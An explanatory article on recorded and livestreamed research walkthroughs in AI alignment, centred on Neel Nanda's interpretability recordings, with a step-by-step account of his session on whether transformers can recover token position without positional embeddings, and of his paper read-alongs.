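# Recorded and livestreamed research walkthroughs in AI alignment

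## What research walkthroughs are and how they began

A research walkthrough is a recording or livestream in which a researcher works on a problem or through a paper while thinking aloud. The practice has a small following in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Most of the alignment examples are in one branch of the field, mechanistic interpretability, and most of those are by Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

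There are two main kinds of research walkthrough. In a research recording, the researcher does new work, such as writing code and running experiments, without knowing how it will turn out, so viewers see how research is produced. In a read-along, someone reads a paper aloud and comments on it, alone or with its authors, which shows how a researcher judges finished work. The two can look much the same on screen, with a shared window and a voice.

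The narrator of a research walkthrough does the work while talking. Lectures, scripted tutorials and interviews cover some of the same material, but they present it differently. A lecturer presents existing results in an order that suits the audience. A tutorial writer has run every step beforehand and knows that the code works. In an interview, the researcher describes from memory how they work.

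The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 podcast conversation, shows how an interview differs from a walkthrough. The host asked how Nanda looks inside a network and comes up with theories about it. Nanda told him to watch the recordings ("Like, why does anyone need any other kind of answer?"), but then described three approaches. Sometimes he runs experiments to confirm a guess, sometimes he tries to break the guess, and sometimes he is confused and plots things to see what turns up. He thought the last had been the most productive. A listener learns these categories, while someone watching the recordings sees the work itself but has to infer which approach Nanda is using and why he left the previous one.

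The categories overlap somewhat. When a paper's authors join a read-along, it becomes something like an interview about the paper. A replication, in which the narrator rebuilds a published result, falls between a tutorial and a research recording, since the narrator knows the result but may still get stuck reproducing it.

### Some terms

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts automatically. Nobody writes the rules by hand, so nobody can read them off afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained network computes its outputs by examining its internal parts. The example Nanda was surest of in the interview is a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. He looked inside and found that the network represents numbers as rotations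 around a circle. It adds two numbers by performing one rotation after the other, and because a full turn ends where it started, the sum wraps around as it does on a clock.

Mechanistic interpretability suits recording better than most subjects. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, a guide he last updated in September 2025, Nanda notes the field's short feedback loops and modest computing needs, and advises beginners to aim for a new plot every few minutes where the experiments allow it. At that pace, a viewer can watch him form and test many guesses in one sitting. If each experiment took a week, most of the footage would be empty. This is probably part of why walkthroughs caught on in this field rather than elsewhere in alignment, though so few people make them that one person's enthusiasm may explain as much.

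Psychologists call what the narrator does "think-aloud", which means saying one's thoughts as they occur during a task, without stopping to explain them. A researcher on camera who pauses to tell viewers what a plot means is briefly teaching rather than thinking aloud, and one who wants viewers to follow will probably do this quite often.

Tacit knowledge is skill that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. Much of a good researcher's skill seems to be tacit, particularly research judgment, which is the ability to choose well among questions, experiments, interpretations and stopping points. Researchers often call this ability taste. Cognitive apprenticeship is teaching in which an expert does real tasks and shows a learner the thinking behind them. Normally the learner then tries the work while the expert watches and corrects. A recording can provide the demonstration, but the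 learner has to get corrections elsewhere.

### Why anyone would record research

The argument for the format starts from the fact that people usually learn to do research by working beside someone who already can. In a short 2023 note, *Domains involving tacit knowledge often rely on apprenticeship*, Andy Matuschak observes that explainer videos and books teach many skills well enough, but that it is hard to become a good researcher or designer that way. He attributes this to tacit knowledge and notes that fields that rely on it tend to have a strong tradition of apprenticeship.

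Mentors are scarce, though. Nanda is unusually willing to mentor, and by the time of his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he had mentored about 50 people in four years. He takes on eight more roughly every six months through MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and meets them in pairs, giving each pair an hour and a half a week. By the time of that interview, his unedited three-hour read-along of a single paper had drawn around 30,000 views. Watching a recording is not the same as being mentored, and an unknown share of viewers will have left after ten minutes. But the recording took him only one evening, and more people can watch it without taking up any more of his time.

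As Nanda describes those weekly meetings, the scholars bring their results and he supplies the priorities and the taste, which are easy for him to give but hard for them to replicate. He often does not read their code, so they may rarely see him do research himself. If so, a recording of him working could offer something that even people with a mentor lack, though it would not include the feedback a mentor gives on their own project.

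The essayist Samo Burja made the general case for teaching tacit knowledge by video in *The YouTube Revolution in Knowledge Transfer* (2019). He defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that verbal or written instruction cannot properly transmit, and his examples range from housekeeping to heart surgery. Before cheap video, he argues, a learner had to be near someone with the skill. A master woodworker's tacit knowledge was lost if he didn't pass it on to the few apprentices in his shop, even if he had written books about his craft. Burja argues that cheap cameras, fast internet connections, search engines and portable screens together now let learners "partially replicate the master-apprentice relationship" from a distance.

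Burja's main example is Julius Yego, a Kenyan javelin thrower who could not find a coach in a country where runners have the prestige. Yego studied recordings of the Norwegian champion Andreas Thorkildsen, took detailed notes and tried to imitate the finer points of the movement. He won the world title in 2015 and Olympic silver in 2016. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because by Burja's own account Yego found a coach six months before the 2012 London Olympics, and he won both medals after that. We also don't know how many other people watched the same throws and made no progress. The story does suggest that careful watching, plus a decade of practice, took one very gifted person most of the way to an Olympic Games.

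Javelin throwing also differs from research in how much a viewer can see, which matters more than the sample size. At one point Burja restricts his claim to "visually apparent" tacit knowledge. A viewer can see all of a throw, but in a research session they see only the code and plots, not the thinking that decides what to plot next. Think-aloud is supposed to reveal that thinking, but it only works for thoughts the researcher can put into words, and tacit knowledge by definition includes some they can't. The viewer therefore has to infer the skill by combining two incomplete records, what the researcher says and what the researcher does.

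Burja also applies the argument to science. He thinks a camera captures things experimenters don't know they know, and he cites JoVE, a peer-reviewed video journal that has collected laboratory recordings since 2006. But a film of a laboratory method mostly shows how to carry out a procedure that someone has already chosen. Alignment researchers would most like to learn how to make that choice, and Burja's essay, which relies mainly on examples like javelins and breaker boxes, doesn't show that video can teach this.

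### Film study, and an objection to it

Parker Conley, who compiled *The Best Tacit Knowledge Videos on Every Subject* in 2024, refers readers to the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt for practical advice on using such videos. Steinhardt takes the sporting comparison further than Burja. He says that nearly all serious athletes study film of rivals, past greats and themselves to pick up ideas and catch their own flaws, and that chess players study other people's games for the same reason. Researchers, he says, mostly just do research, talk to an adviser and hope this is enough to keep improving.

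Ideally, on this view, a researcher would watch the best people in the field at work, but much of that work is internal, and nobody routinely films scientists. Published papers don't show it either, because they contain only the finished product and the thoughts that the writer can defend to a wide audience. As substitutes, Steinhardt recommends blogs where scientists give unguarded reactions to other people's papers, and streams of people programming. To learn about decisions that take years to play out, he reads detailed histories of science, preferably ones that include the dead ends.

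One critic accepted the need but thought the proposal conflated different skills. He argued that reading a statistician's reactions to a paper shows you expertise in judging research, and that plenty of people judge prior work well without producing anything new. He thought that live programming, or sitting with an expert and watching them work, came closer to showing how new research is done. The reply was that research takes many skills, and that judging prior work is one of the more important ones, more so than programming in most fields. The critic agreed that it was important but didn't think it was the part people needed help with, since it comes fairly naturally to anyone who reads a lot of papers.

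He also had doubts about the analogy itself. Everyone who plays a sport is trying to win the same game, but in a young field like alignment, two researchers rarely want to do exactly the same research. A viewer therefore has to adapt what works rather than copy it, and check what gets lost.

The critic seems right that judging research and doing it are separate skills, whichever matters more. Read-alongs show the first, and research recordings show the second. Someone who watches only read-alongs may well get better at reading papers, but has little reason to expect their experiments to improve. The translation problem is perhaps milder than he suggests within mechanistic interpretability, where people share software and a standard set of techniques, and worse for anyone who comes to Nanda's recordings from another part of alignment.

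### How the practice reached interpretability

Nanda credits Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI who had made a video called "Let's Play: Building Blocks of Interpretability". "Let's Play" is a genre in which people film themselves playing a video game and talk over it, and "Building Blocks of Interpretability" is a paper with interactive graphics. Cammarata did the same with the paper, reading it through and playing with the graphics. Nanda told The Inside View that, according to Cammarata, people seemed to really like the video and making it took trivial effort compared with writing the paper.

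In 2021, researchers at the AI company Anthropic made something close to a research walkthrough, a set of informal videos about transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. On the *Transformer Circuit Videos* page, they ask viewers to treat the videos like talks on early results at a research group meeting and warn that errors are very possible. The videos are as informal as a walkthrough, but the speakers report thoughts they have already had instead of working live. A more polished paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, later superseded the first couple of videos.

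Nanda had co-written that paper and thought that most people did not understand it. In October 2022, with Cammarata's example in mind, he talked through it for three hours, and this became his first walkthrough. The first research recording followed on 1 November. Nanda (2022) presented it in *Real-Time Research Recording* as an experiment in publishing "warts and all" research. The recording was about whether a small transformer can work out the order of its inputs when that information is not built in.

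He added that he had chosen a small, self-contained question because it would make a good example to record, and that he would not have published the session if it had been too messy. Both are forms of staging, which means any rehearsal, editing, selective release or choice of problem that makes recorded work look different from ordinary work. Staging isn't necessarily dishonest, and in this case he disclosed it himself.

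More followed quickly. Nanda's own blog index has seven entries of this general sort over five months:

| Date | Subject | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2022 | *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | Read-along |
| 1 November 2022 | Whether a transformer can re-derive positional information | Research recording |
| 7 November 2022 | *Interpretability in the Wild*, with three of its authors | Read-along |
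| 22 November 2022 | *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, with Charles Frye, first of two parts | Read-along |
| 27 December 2022 | *Toy Models of Superposition* | Read-along |
| 4 February 2023 | Memorisation in the language model GPT-2 Small | Advising call about a project |
| 12 March 2023 | Reverse-engineering modular addition | Replication of a paper |

Only one of the seven is clearly a research recording. The advising call is related to the format, but it is more like one of the weekly mentoring meetings than either kind of walkthrough.

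### How many there are

The blog index leaves out much of what Nanda made. In the 2023 interview he said that his YouTube channel had seven hours of research recordings, and that he had another 16 hours that he "should really get around to putting out sometime". It is unclear whether he did. Nanda has probably done more of this than anyone else in the field, and the two sets of recordings total 23 hours, or about three working days.

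Other makers of walkthroughs are hard to find. In 2023, the host of The Inside View told Nanda that he was one of the only people making paper walkthroughs. Nanda is also the only alignment researcher under the heading for research, studying and problem solving in Conley's list of videos, last updated in August 2024, and his research recordings are the first example Conley gives. The same section includes Matuschak, who has recorded himself researching and studying quantum mechanics, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who thinks through mathematics problems in real time. Conley thinks that reliance on apprenticeship limits the spread of tacit knowledge and that videos could help it spread. He asked readers to send in anything that a couple of undirected searches would not turn up, reasoning that the shortage is of quantity, not quality.

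That absence is some evidence that no second alignment researcher had been publishing hours of unscripted work. Conley posted the list on a forum where, as he notes, people discuss AI safety research a lot, and many of the entries came from readers, so somebody would quite likely have submitted such recordings. Conley was unsure whether video would benefit research as it already has cooking and housekeeping.

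Conley's preference for quantity also has a drawback. He added a warning to the finance section from a reader who works in trading, who wrote that charlatans in that field can hide behind noisy returns and slick slides for a very long time. An athlete who studies film can tell from the results which throws were worth copying, but research results are slower and noisier, so viewers mostly have to choose whom to watch by reputation. The problem has hardly come up yet in alignment, which has one well-known maker of walkthroughs, but it would if many more people took Conley's advice.

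The situation seems much the same in 2025. In his guide from that September, Nanda still sends beginners to "several research walkthroughs" on his own channel, as examples of what tiny exploratory projects look like and how fast to move. He apologises in the guide for linking so often to his own work, which he says he knows best, so his choice of links is only weak evidence that there were no other walkthroughs to link to. No comparable series from 2025 or 2026 has come to light, from Nanda or anyone else in alignment, though a stream that nobody announced or listed would be easy to miss.

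## One recorded research session, step by step

The research recording that Nanda published on 1 November 2022 follows one question from setting up the experiment to a partial answer. He wanted to show what actual research can look like, including how long things take, how often they go wrong, what he is thinking and keeping in his head, what being confused looks like, and how he tries to make progress. He also wanted to test and produce a demo of EasyTransformer (now TransformerLens), a software library he was writing for interpretability work.

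### The question

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers called a vector. A transformer passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer usually has two parts: attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the vector at each position separately.

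For every position, attention computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position n, it scores each position it can use by taking the dot product of that position's key with the query at n. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer sums the values using those weights. If one key matches the query far better than the rest, the layer effectively copies the value from that position. In models that generate text from left to right, a causal mask limits position n to positions 1 to n, so that the model cannot use tokens it has yet to predict.

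Apart from the mask, nothing in this calculation depends on a token's position. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda calls it one of the weirdnesses of transformers that a token is just as easy to attend to however far back it is. Designers usually address this by adding information about position. One common way is to add a positional embedding, a different vector for each position, to each token's vector before the first layer. The same word then has a different vector in third position than in ninth.

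In the recording, Nanda left out the positional embeddings and trained a small transformer to output, at each position, the token just before it. The task is fairly easy with positional embeddings. In *Sparse attention 4*, a January 2026 blog post, Liu trained a single attention layer on the same task using two-dimensional vectors. The positional embedding for the previous position moved in the opposite direction from all the others, which was enough to give the previous token most of the attention weight.

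Without positional embeddings, a single layer cannot predict the previous token. Take the sequences A B C D and A C B D. At D, the right answer is C in the first and B in the second. But D has the same query in both, and the layer compares it with the same four keys and adds up the same four values. Order doesn't affect the sum, so the output at D is identical and must be wrong for at least one sequence. Adding an MLP afterwards doesn't help, because it receives the same vector in both cases.

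A single layer can still do a little better than chance. In *Sparse attention 2*, Liu expected such a model to learn nothing, but found that it learned to give the current token very little weight. With two tokens, this solves the task because only one other token is left. With longer sequences, the model can only pick at random among the earlier tokens, so it is right about one time in three for a sequence of four and one time in 49 for a sequence of fifty.

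### How a second layer can recover the order

A second layer helps because of the causal mask. In A B C D, the first layer's output at position 2 draws on A and B. In A C B D, it draws on A and C. The second layer therefore uses different vectors to update D in each sequence, and can give different answers. Irie (2025) makes the general form of this argument in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* He traces the result to work he co-wrote in 2019 and complains that people keep rediscovering it.

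This shows that two layers can tell the sequences apart, but not how a model would find the previous token. One possible mechanism uses averages. Suppose every sequence starts with the same distinctive token, and the first layer gives equal weight to every position it can use. Position n then gives weight 1/n to that first token. If the first token's value vector has a 1 in a slot where all other tokens have a 0, the slot will contain a different number at each position, such as 1 at position 1, 0.5 at position 2 and 0.25 at position 4.

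The second layer has to turn these numbers into a preference for the previous place. Suppose the first layer's MLP has converted 1/n back into n. The second layer could then score each position m as

−λ(m − (n − 1))²

where λ sets how sharp the preference is. The score is highest when m is n − 1, the previous position. Attention can only compute dot products, but this is one in disguise. Multiplying out the square gives 2λ(n − 1)m − λm², plus a term that is the same for every m and so cancels in the softmax. What remains is the dot product of a query (n − 1, 1) with a key (2λm, −λm²). If λ is 5, the closest competitors, which are the current token and the one two places back, each score 5 less than the previous token, and the previous token gets nearly 99% of the weight.

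The hard part is converting 1/n back into n. Positions 50 and 51 contain 0.02 and about 0.0196, which differ by only 0.0004, and the gap between neighbouring positions keeps shrinking, roughly as 1/n². *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) also notes that telling neighbouring positions apart with this signal requires parameter values that grow rapidly with sequence length. If the second layer skipped the conversion and applied the squared-distance rule to the raw averages, λ would have to be 180 to separate positions 2 and 3 as sharply as before, and about 30 million to do the same for positions 49 and 50.

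*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) supports the idea with two theorems. The first shows that one layer can recover absolute positions, and the second that later layers can use them to compute relative ones, such as "one place back". The theorems prove that weights that do this exist, but not that training will find them.

Averaging leaves other clues to position, such as the length of the resulting vector. An average of many unrelated vectors tends to be shorter than an average of a few, because the vectors partly cancel out, so the length gives some indication of how many tokens were averaged. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that positional information is present even in a transformer with random, frozen weights. The experimenters trained a probe, a small separate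 model, to predict position from the transformer's vectors, and it did better as they added layers.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose a different clue: neighbouring positions average over nearly the same tokens, so their vectors end up similar. If the token vectors are all at right angles and the weights are equal, the cosine similarity between positions n and m, with n the smaller, is √(n/m). That is 0.89 for positions 4 and 5, but 0.5 for positions 4 and 16. In small transformers trained on four tasks that need positional information, the researchers measured how often a nearer position had the more similar vector. It did about half the time before the first layer, as expected by chance, and between 80% and 95% of the time after it. Vector length was less reliable. It tended to fall steadily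 with position in untrained models, but training disturbed the order, and in one example the last layer reversed it. This is evidence against length being the whole explanation, though the models don't necessarily use every clue that can be measured.

### From the question to a training run

Nanda first decided how to turn the question "can a transformer re-derive positional information?" into a training task. He chose predicting the previous token, which has one right answer at each position. A model that cannot recover the order can only guess at that answer, whereas a model trained on ordinary text might do fairly well without knowing the order, since the words alone carry a lot of information. He also chose the task partly because it suited a recording.

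The next step was training, which repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. The loss spiked at times during the session, and Nanda spent about 15 minutes trying to debug this.

Too high a learning rate is a common cause of such spikes, and Liu's later experiments on the same task show how this can happen. His model had arranged its token vectors around a circle, as far apart as possible. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the adjustments were so large that some tokens swapped places. During the swaps, the model assigned high probability to wrong answers for those tokens, and Liu matched this to a spike at around 6,000 steps.

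In a comment under Nanda's post, a viewer called MadHatter agreed that the learning rate was too high and said that the spikes almost certainly came from writing "max" instead of "min" in the learning-rate schedule. Researchers often start training with a small learning rate and raise it over the first steps, which they call a warm-up. For a warm-up of 100 steps, the program multiplies the learning rate by min(1, step/100). This multiplier is 0.5 at step 50, reaches 1 at step 100 and stays there. With max(1, step/100), the multiplier is 1 from the start, so there is no warm-up, and after step 100 it grows without limit, reaching 10 at step 1,000. MadHatter pointed out that this would explain why training worked for a while and then went wrong.

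This is the viewer's diagnosis, and Nanda did not reply to it in the thread, but the evidence for it is fairly good. MadHatter then changed the max to a min in Nanda's published notebook and got a much smoother loss curve. That is a direct test, although it was one person's rerun and a smoother curve doesn't rule out other problems.

If MadHatter was right, Nanda's 15 minutes of debugging missed the cause, and he published the notebook with the mistake still in it. Viewers would have seen a realistic search for a bug without learning from the video what the bug was, and they might have copied the faulty line into their own code.

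The mistake doesn't undermine the main result, because Nanda's two-layer model learned the task anyway. A learning rate that is too high can stop a model from learning a task it is capable of learning, but it can't enable a model to learn a task that is beyond it. The mistake would have mattered much more if the model had failed, because Nanda might have concluded that two layers were not enough when the real problem was one wrong word in the training code.

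### Plotting, interpreting and stopping

Once the model worked, Nanda used what he calls his go-to toolkit to study how it worked. MadHatter again gives the best written description of what he found. By the end of the video, there were "fairly clean positional embeddings coming out of MLP0", the MLP in the first layer (layers are numbered from zero). MadHatter also noticed that tokens in the second layer attended to themselves.

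The first observation broadly fits the averaging mechanism, in which the first layer works out the position and the second uses it. But it fits almost as well with a first layer that relies on vector length or the similarity of neighbours, since an MLP could turn any of these into a clean positional signal. Deciding between them would require interfering with one cue at a time and checking whether the model still finds the previous token.

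The second observation is more puzzling, because in the mechanism above the current token gets less than 1% of the second layer's weight. MadHatter guessed that the model might be erasing information about the current token. This is plausible, because a transformer normally adds each layer's output to the vector already there, so information about the current token remains at the end and interferes with predicting the right answer. A layer that attends to the current token could cancel that information out.

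Nanda stopped at about this point and asked viewers whether he should make a second half. At least one group wanted it, but no later entry in his blog index continues the problem. TransformerLens' *Tutorials* page accurately describes the accompanying notebook as making "a start at analysing" the model.

In the comments, Nanda uses "surface area" to mean having some model of a problem without fully understanding it. In practice, this means having a list of confusing phenomena, some ideas that seem useful and some things to investigate next. The session got him that far. He had shown that the model could do the task and had a good idea of where to look next, but he did not yet have an explanation.

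### What other researchers had found

*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) had answered much the same question for full-sized language models seven months before the recording. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote *Interpretability in the Wild*, the paper Nanda covered in his next read-along, pointed out the earlier paper in a comment on the post. Nanda replied that he hadn't seen it when he made the recording, though someone had since mentioned it on Twitter. So he didn't know how the experiment would turn out, but he could have looked up much of the answer.

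Haviv and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on a large collection of English text and compared their perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. It was 13.10 without positional information, 13.05 with learned positional embeddings, and 12.51 with the best method they tried. The models without positional information were always slightly worse, but by much less than most people would have expected.

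Haviv and colleagues also trained probes to read each token's position from the model's vectors. After the first layer, the probes did no better than chance, but by the middle layers they did about as well as on a model with learned positional embeddings. They became less precise later in the sequence, as the shrinking gaps in 1/n would predict, although the other clues also get weaker with distance. To check that the model used token order, Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before the one it had to predict, and the average loss rose from about 4 to about 11. They conjectured that the model in effect counts the tokens before each one.

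Another commenter on the recording guessed that the trick wouldn't work without the causal mask, and Nanda agreed, since the problem would then be completely symmetric. Haviv and colleagues had already tested this too, by training a model without a causal mask to fill in missing words. Its perplexity was 147 without positional information and about 4 with it.

Averaging does not fully explain a more recent result. In *Sparse attention 7*, Liu trained two-layer models on sequences of ten random tokens to retrieve the token at one chosen position. The models found early and late tokens easily but did badly on those in the middle. Averaging explains why early tokens were easy, since 1/n changes quickly there, but not why late tokens were easier than middle ones. When Liu added MLPs and the usual connections that carry each vector past a layer, the long stretch of poor results became more irregular.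 Nanda's model had an MLP, so Liu's simpler models may not be a good guide to it.

The question also matters outside toy models. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) studies language models in which some attention layers have no positional encoding ("NoPE") and others mix information between nearby tokens. It reports that the layers without encodings favor recent tokens, and it identifies only one earlier study of how those layers represent position.

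### The recording compared with a paper

The paper by Haviv and colleagues makes it fairly easy to imagine what Nanda would have printed if he had written up his result.

| Part of the work | In the recording | In a paper |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Nanda works out what to train the model on | The finished task, in a sentence or two |
| Training | About 15 minutes of trouble with loss spikes | The final settings, probably in an appendix |
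| Evidence | A toy model and the plots he made along the way | Several models, with controls such as removing the causal mask |
| Explanation | Signs of a positional signal after the first layer | A tested mechanism, or a conjecture labelled as one |
| Earlier work | Left for commenters to point out | A section on related work |

The paper is the better source on whether transformers can recover positional information, because it has much better evidence and puts the result in context. The recording is more useful for seeing what it took to get a result at all. Liu's blog posts fall in between. He reports his first reaction to the one-layer result ("how could this task possibly be solved?") and explains a loss spike that a formal paper would probably have left out, but he wrote the posts after he had worked out what was going on.

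The learning-rate bug shows the difference best. A paper would probably have reported a 100-step learning-rate warmup, because the code was apparently meant to do that. Readers would have had no reason to doubt it and, without the code, no way to check. MadHatter could see the spikes in the video and then find the line in the notebook.

The recording left out some of the reasoning. Nanda used Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Garrett Baker, a viewer who otherwise found the session very helpful, complained that Nanda explained the code he wrote himself but not the code that Copilot filled in. Nanda wondered whether he should turn Copilot off.

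## Reading a paper aloud

Anyone who only wants a paper's results can read the paper. A read-along adds the narrator's opinions about which parts matter, which parts a reader can skip, which claims may not hold up, and where people tend to get lost. Nanda offered roughly this when he posted his first one, *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, after leaving Anthropic. He warned that the opinions were his own and that his co-authors might disagree with any of them.

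He made it in one take, with no preparation. He told The Inside View that he sat in a call booth at a Bay Area co-working space until 3am, talking into his laptop's microphone and drawing diagrams on its trackpad.

### A passage to skip

The paper, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), explains how to break a transformer into parts that people can understand one at a time. One such part is the attention head. An attention layer usually has several heads, and each does its own attention calculation and adds the result to the token's vector. The paper writes the output of a head as

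h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x

Here x contains one vector per token, and A contains the attention weights. The matrix W_V turns a token's vector into a value, and W_O turns the result into the head's output. The symbol ⊗ denotes a tensor product. The paper calls tensors "the natural language" for this operation and refers readers who don't know the notation to an appendix. Someone reading alone could easily conclude that they have to learn tensor products before continuing.

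Nanda thinks readers shouldn't bother with the paper's tensor products and eigenvalues. In *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, published four days after the video, he writes that they "have the worst effort per unit insight of the paper". The video evidently gave similar advice, because one viewer said the most useful parts were those indicating which maths mattered and which, like tensor products, did not.

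Without the tensor product, the formula for the output at position i is

h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

This means multiplying every token's vector by the same matrix, W_O W_V, then taking a weighted average using the weights in A. Suppose the second token gives 75% of its attention to the first token, whose vector is (1, 0), and 25% to itself, with the vector (0, 1), and that W_O W_V doubles the first number in a vector and erases the second. Multiplying first gives (2, 0) and (0, 0), whose weighted average is (1.5, 0). Averaging first gives (0.75, 0.25), and multiplying that also gives (1.5, 0). The order makes no difference because A only mixes positions and W_O W_V only changes the vector at each position.

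Nanda would rather readers spent their effort on a consequence of this separation that he calls skip-trigram bugs. A model with one attention layer can learn phrases like "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" by attending from "in" or "at" back to "keep" and making "mind" or "bay" more likely. The current word affects how much attention "keep" gets, but not what the head copies from it. As chrisg777 explains in reading notes on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a head that makes "bay" more likely when it attends from "at" to "keep" also does so when it attends from "in", which makes "keep in bay" more likely too.

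The advice to skip is easier to follow for someone who already knows what ⊗ means. The notation comes back later, when the paper splits a whole one-layer model into separate paths, and a reader who ignored it completely would get stuck there. The notes by chrisg777 define it in one line (A ⊗ W applied to x means AxWᵀ), which seems about the right amount of effort.

### A result to doubt

Nanda's list also shows what an author can add about whether a result will replicate. The example is induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "Neel Nanda" came earlier in a text and the current word is "Neel", an induction head looks at the word that followed "Neel" last time and predicts "Nanda". This takes two layers, because the first has to record, at "Nanda", that the previous word was "Neel" before the second can search for that record.

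*In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, a follow-up paper that Nanda also co-wrote, reports that these heads form at about the same point in training in all the models it covers. Nanda calls this very cool but "somewhat overblown". In his own preliminary experiments, the timing seemed quite sensitive to the learning rate and to how the model encodes position, though he was still impressed that it didn't depend on model size. He gives no figures, so his remarks are only a reason to check the result before relying on it. But someone who read only the paper would not know that one of its authors had these doubts, or what to vary to test them.

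### How viewers received it

By the time of the 2023 interview, the first read-along had about 5,000 views, and Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the British prime minister, had retweeted it. Several people told Nanda that the paper had made no sense to them until they listened to the walkthrough.

The comments under *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework* are mostly positive too. The viewer who valued being told what to skip was a master's student in AI with a maths background. They had tried to read the paper before with little success and now felt they understood its overall results pretty well. Another viewer called the video fantastic but still hadn't quite figured the paper out and planned to rewatch at least parts of it. This viewer found the induction heads section hardest and wanted more examples there.

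These are the impressions of people who liked the video enough to comment, and nobody tested what they had learned. The second viewer's trouble is still informative because induction heads are among the things Nanda most wants readers to understand. Nanda had worked on the idea for a long time, which probably made it hard for him to tell how much explanation a newcomer would need.

### Reading with the authors

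For his next read-along, *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda chose a paper that he had not worked on and wanted to understand better. Three of its authors, Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy and Alexandre Variengien, joined him. The paper traces how 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small work together to complete a sentence in which John and Mary go to the shops and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The correct completion is "Mary". In the video, they discuss the main themes and then read through the technical details.

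A remark by Conmy shows what authors can contribute. Some heads in GPT-2 Small are "backup heads", which take over if a researcher disables the heads that normally do the job. A commenter under *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that this comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one part. Nanda also found this intuitive, but remembered Conmy mentioning in the video that GPT-Neo, a similar model, seemed to have some backup heads. As far as the commenter recalled, GPT-Neo was trained without dropout.

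Someone who had experimented on GPT-Neo then gave more detail. Disabling three particular heads improved the model's predictions, so those heads were apparently doing harm. But once a fourth head was disabled, disabling the same three made the predictions worse, so they were now compensating for the fourth. The experimenter had the impression that models without dropout also compensate in this way, but less.

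Authors can also say what they have not worked out. Nanda's post lists open questions from Variengien and Conmy, with Variengien's notes on which are hard and which are tractable. Someone looking for a project could use this list more easily than the few sentences on future work that usually end a paper.

The questioner matters as much as the authors, though. Nanda already knew the field well, so he was unlikely to ask everything a beginner would. It is also harder to say that part of a paper is a waste of time when its authors are on the call. Since he trimmed this recording, viewers can't be sure which confusions or digressions he cut.

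Nanda later did more of his read-alongs as conversations, mainly because he would turn up to an appointment but put off recording alone. The host of The Inside View listened to one at the gym. This puzzled Nanda, who had chosen video because of the diagrams, but the host had still taken in a discussion of why very low losses cause numerical problems.

### Reading cold

Videos of an outsider reading an alignment paper for the first time are much harder to find. The closest example is from physics. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andy Matuschak — The reason most learning tools fail*, host Dwarkesh Patel describes sitting beside Matuschak while he studied the first chapter of a quantum mechanics textbook. Matuschak spent about 15 minutes on each page and continued for three hours. He stopped whenever he wasn't sure he had understood, for example when the book drew an analogy between a classical equation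 and a quantum one.

Patel had tried the same material a week earlier. Watching Matuschak, he realised that he hadn't understood some points either and had read past them without noticing. This seems to be a common problem. In *Reading mathematics for understanding*, Shepherd and van de Sande compared three faculty members and three graduate students with first-year undergraduates, and the undergraduates were less aware of their own confusion. A paper's author is badly placed to demonstrate how to notice confusion, because little in the paper still confuses them.

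Matuschak said that he had been "effectively trying to perform" for Patel and would have taken breaks if he had been alone, so the session was not quite ordinary reading. He was also reading a textbook, which is written to teach beginners, while most papers are written for readers who already know the field.

The main weakness of a cold reading is that the reader can't tell whether a difficult passage is worth the effort. *Understanding the tensor product formulation in transformer circuits*, a written example, works through the passage that Nanda recommends skipping. The writer had forgotten almost everything about tensor products, and revised the post after a commenter cleared up the difference between functions of the form ax + by and axy. The post shows other readers where the paper is hard, but they would need someone like Nanda to tell them that this part hardly matters.

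### How experts read

For *Physicists Reading Physics*, Bazerman interviewed seven research physicists. Six interviews lasted between 90 minutes and two hours, and he spent about 250 minutes with the seventh physicist over three sessions. He also watched four of the seven search for or read articles.

They looked at only about a quarter of the articles whose titles contained a word that caught their attention. With many of these, they read the introduction and conclusion, perhaps glanced at the figures, and filed the article away. When they read further, they rarely went from beginning to end. They jumped back and forth, looking for whatever was new to them, and often assumed that the derivations were correct.

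A three-hour reading of a whole paper is therefore unusual, even for an expert. Viewers see how Nanda reads a paper he considers essential, but not how he decides that most papers aren't worth that much time. Bazerman's physicists also chose what to skip based on their own research. Theorists often went straight to the results of an experimental paper and ignored the methods, which someone planning a similar experiment would need. Nanda's advice on what to skip is for people entering mechanistic interpretability, so a mathematician hoping to extend the framework might still want to read about the tensor products.

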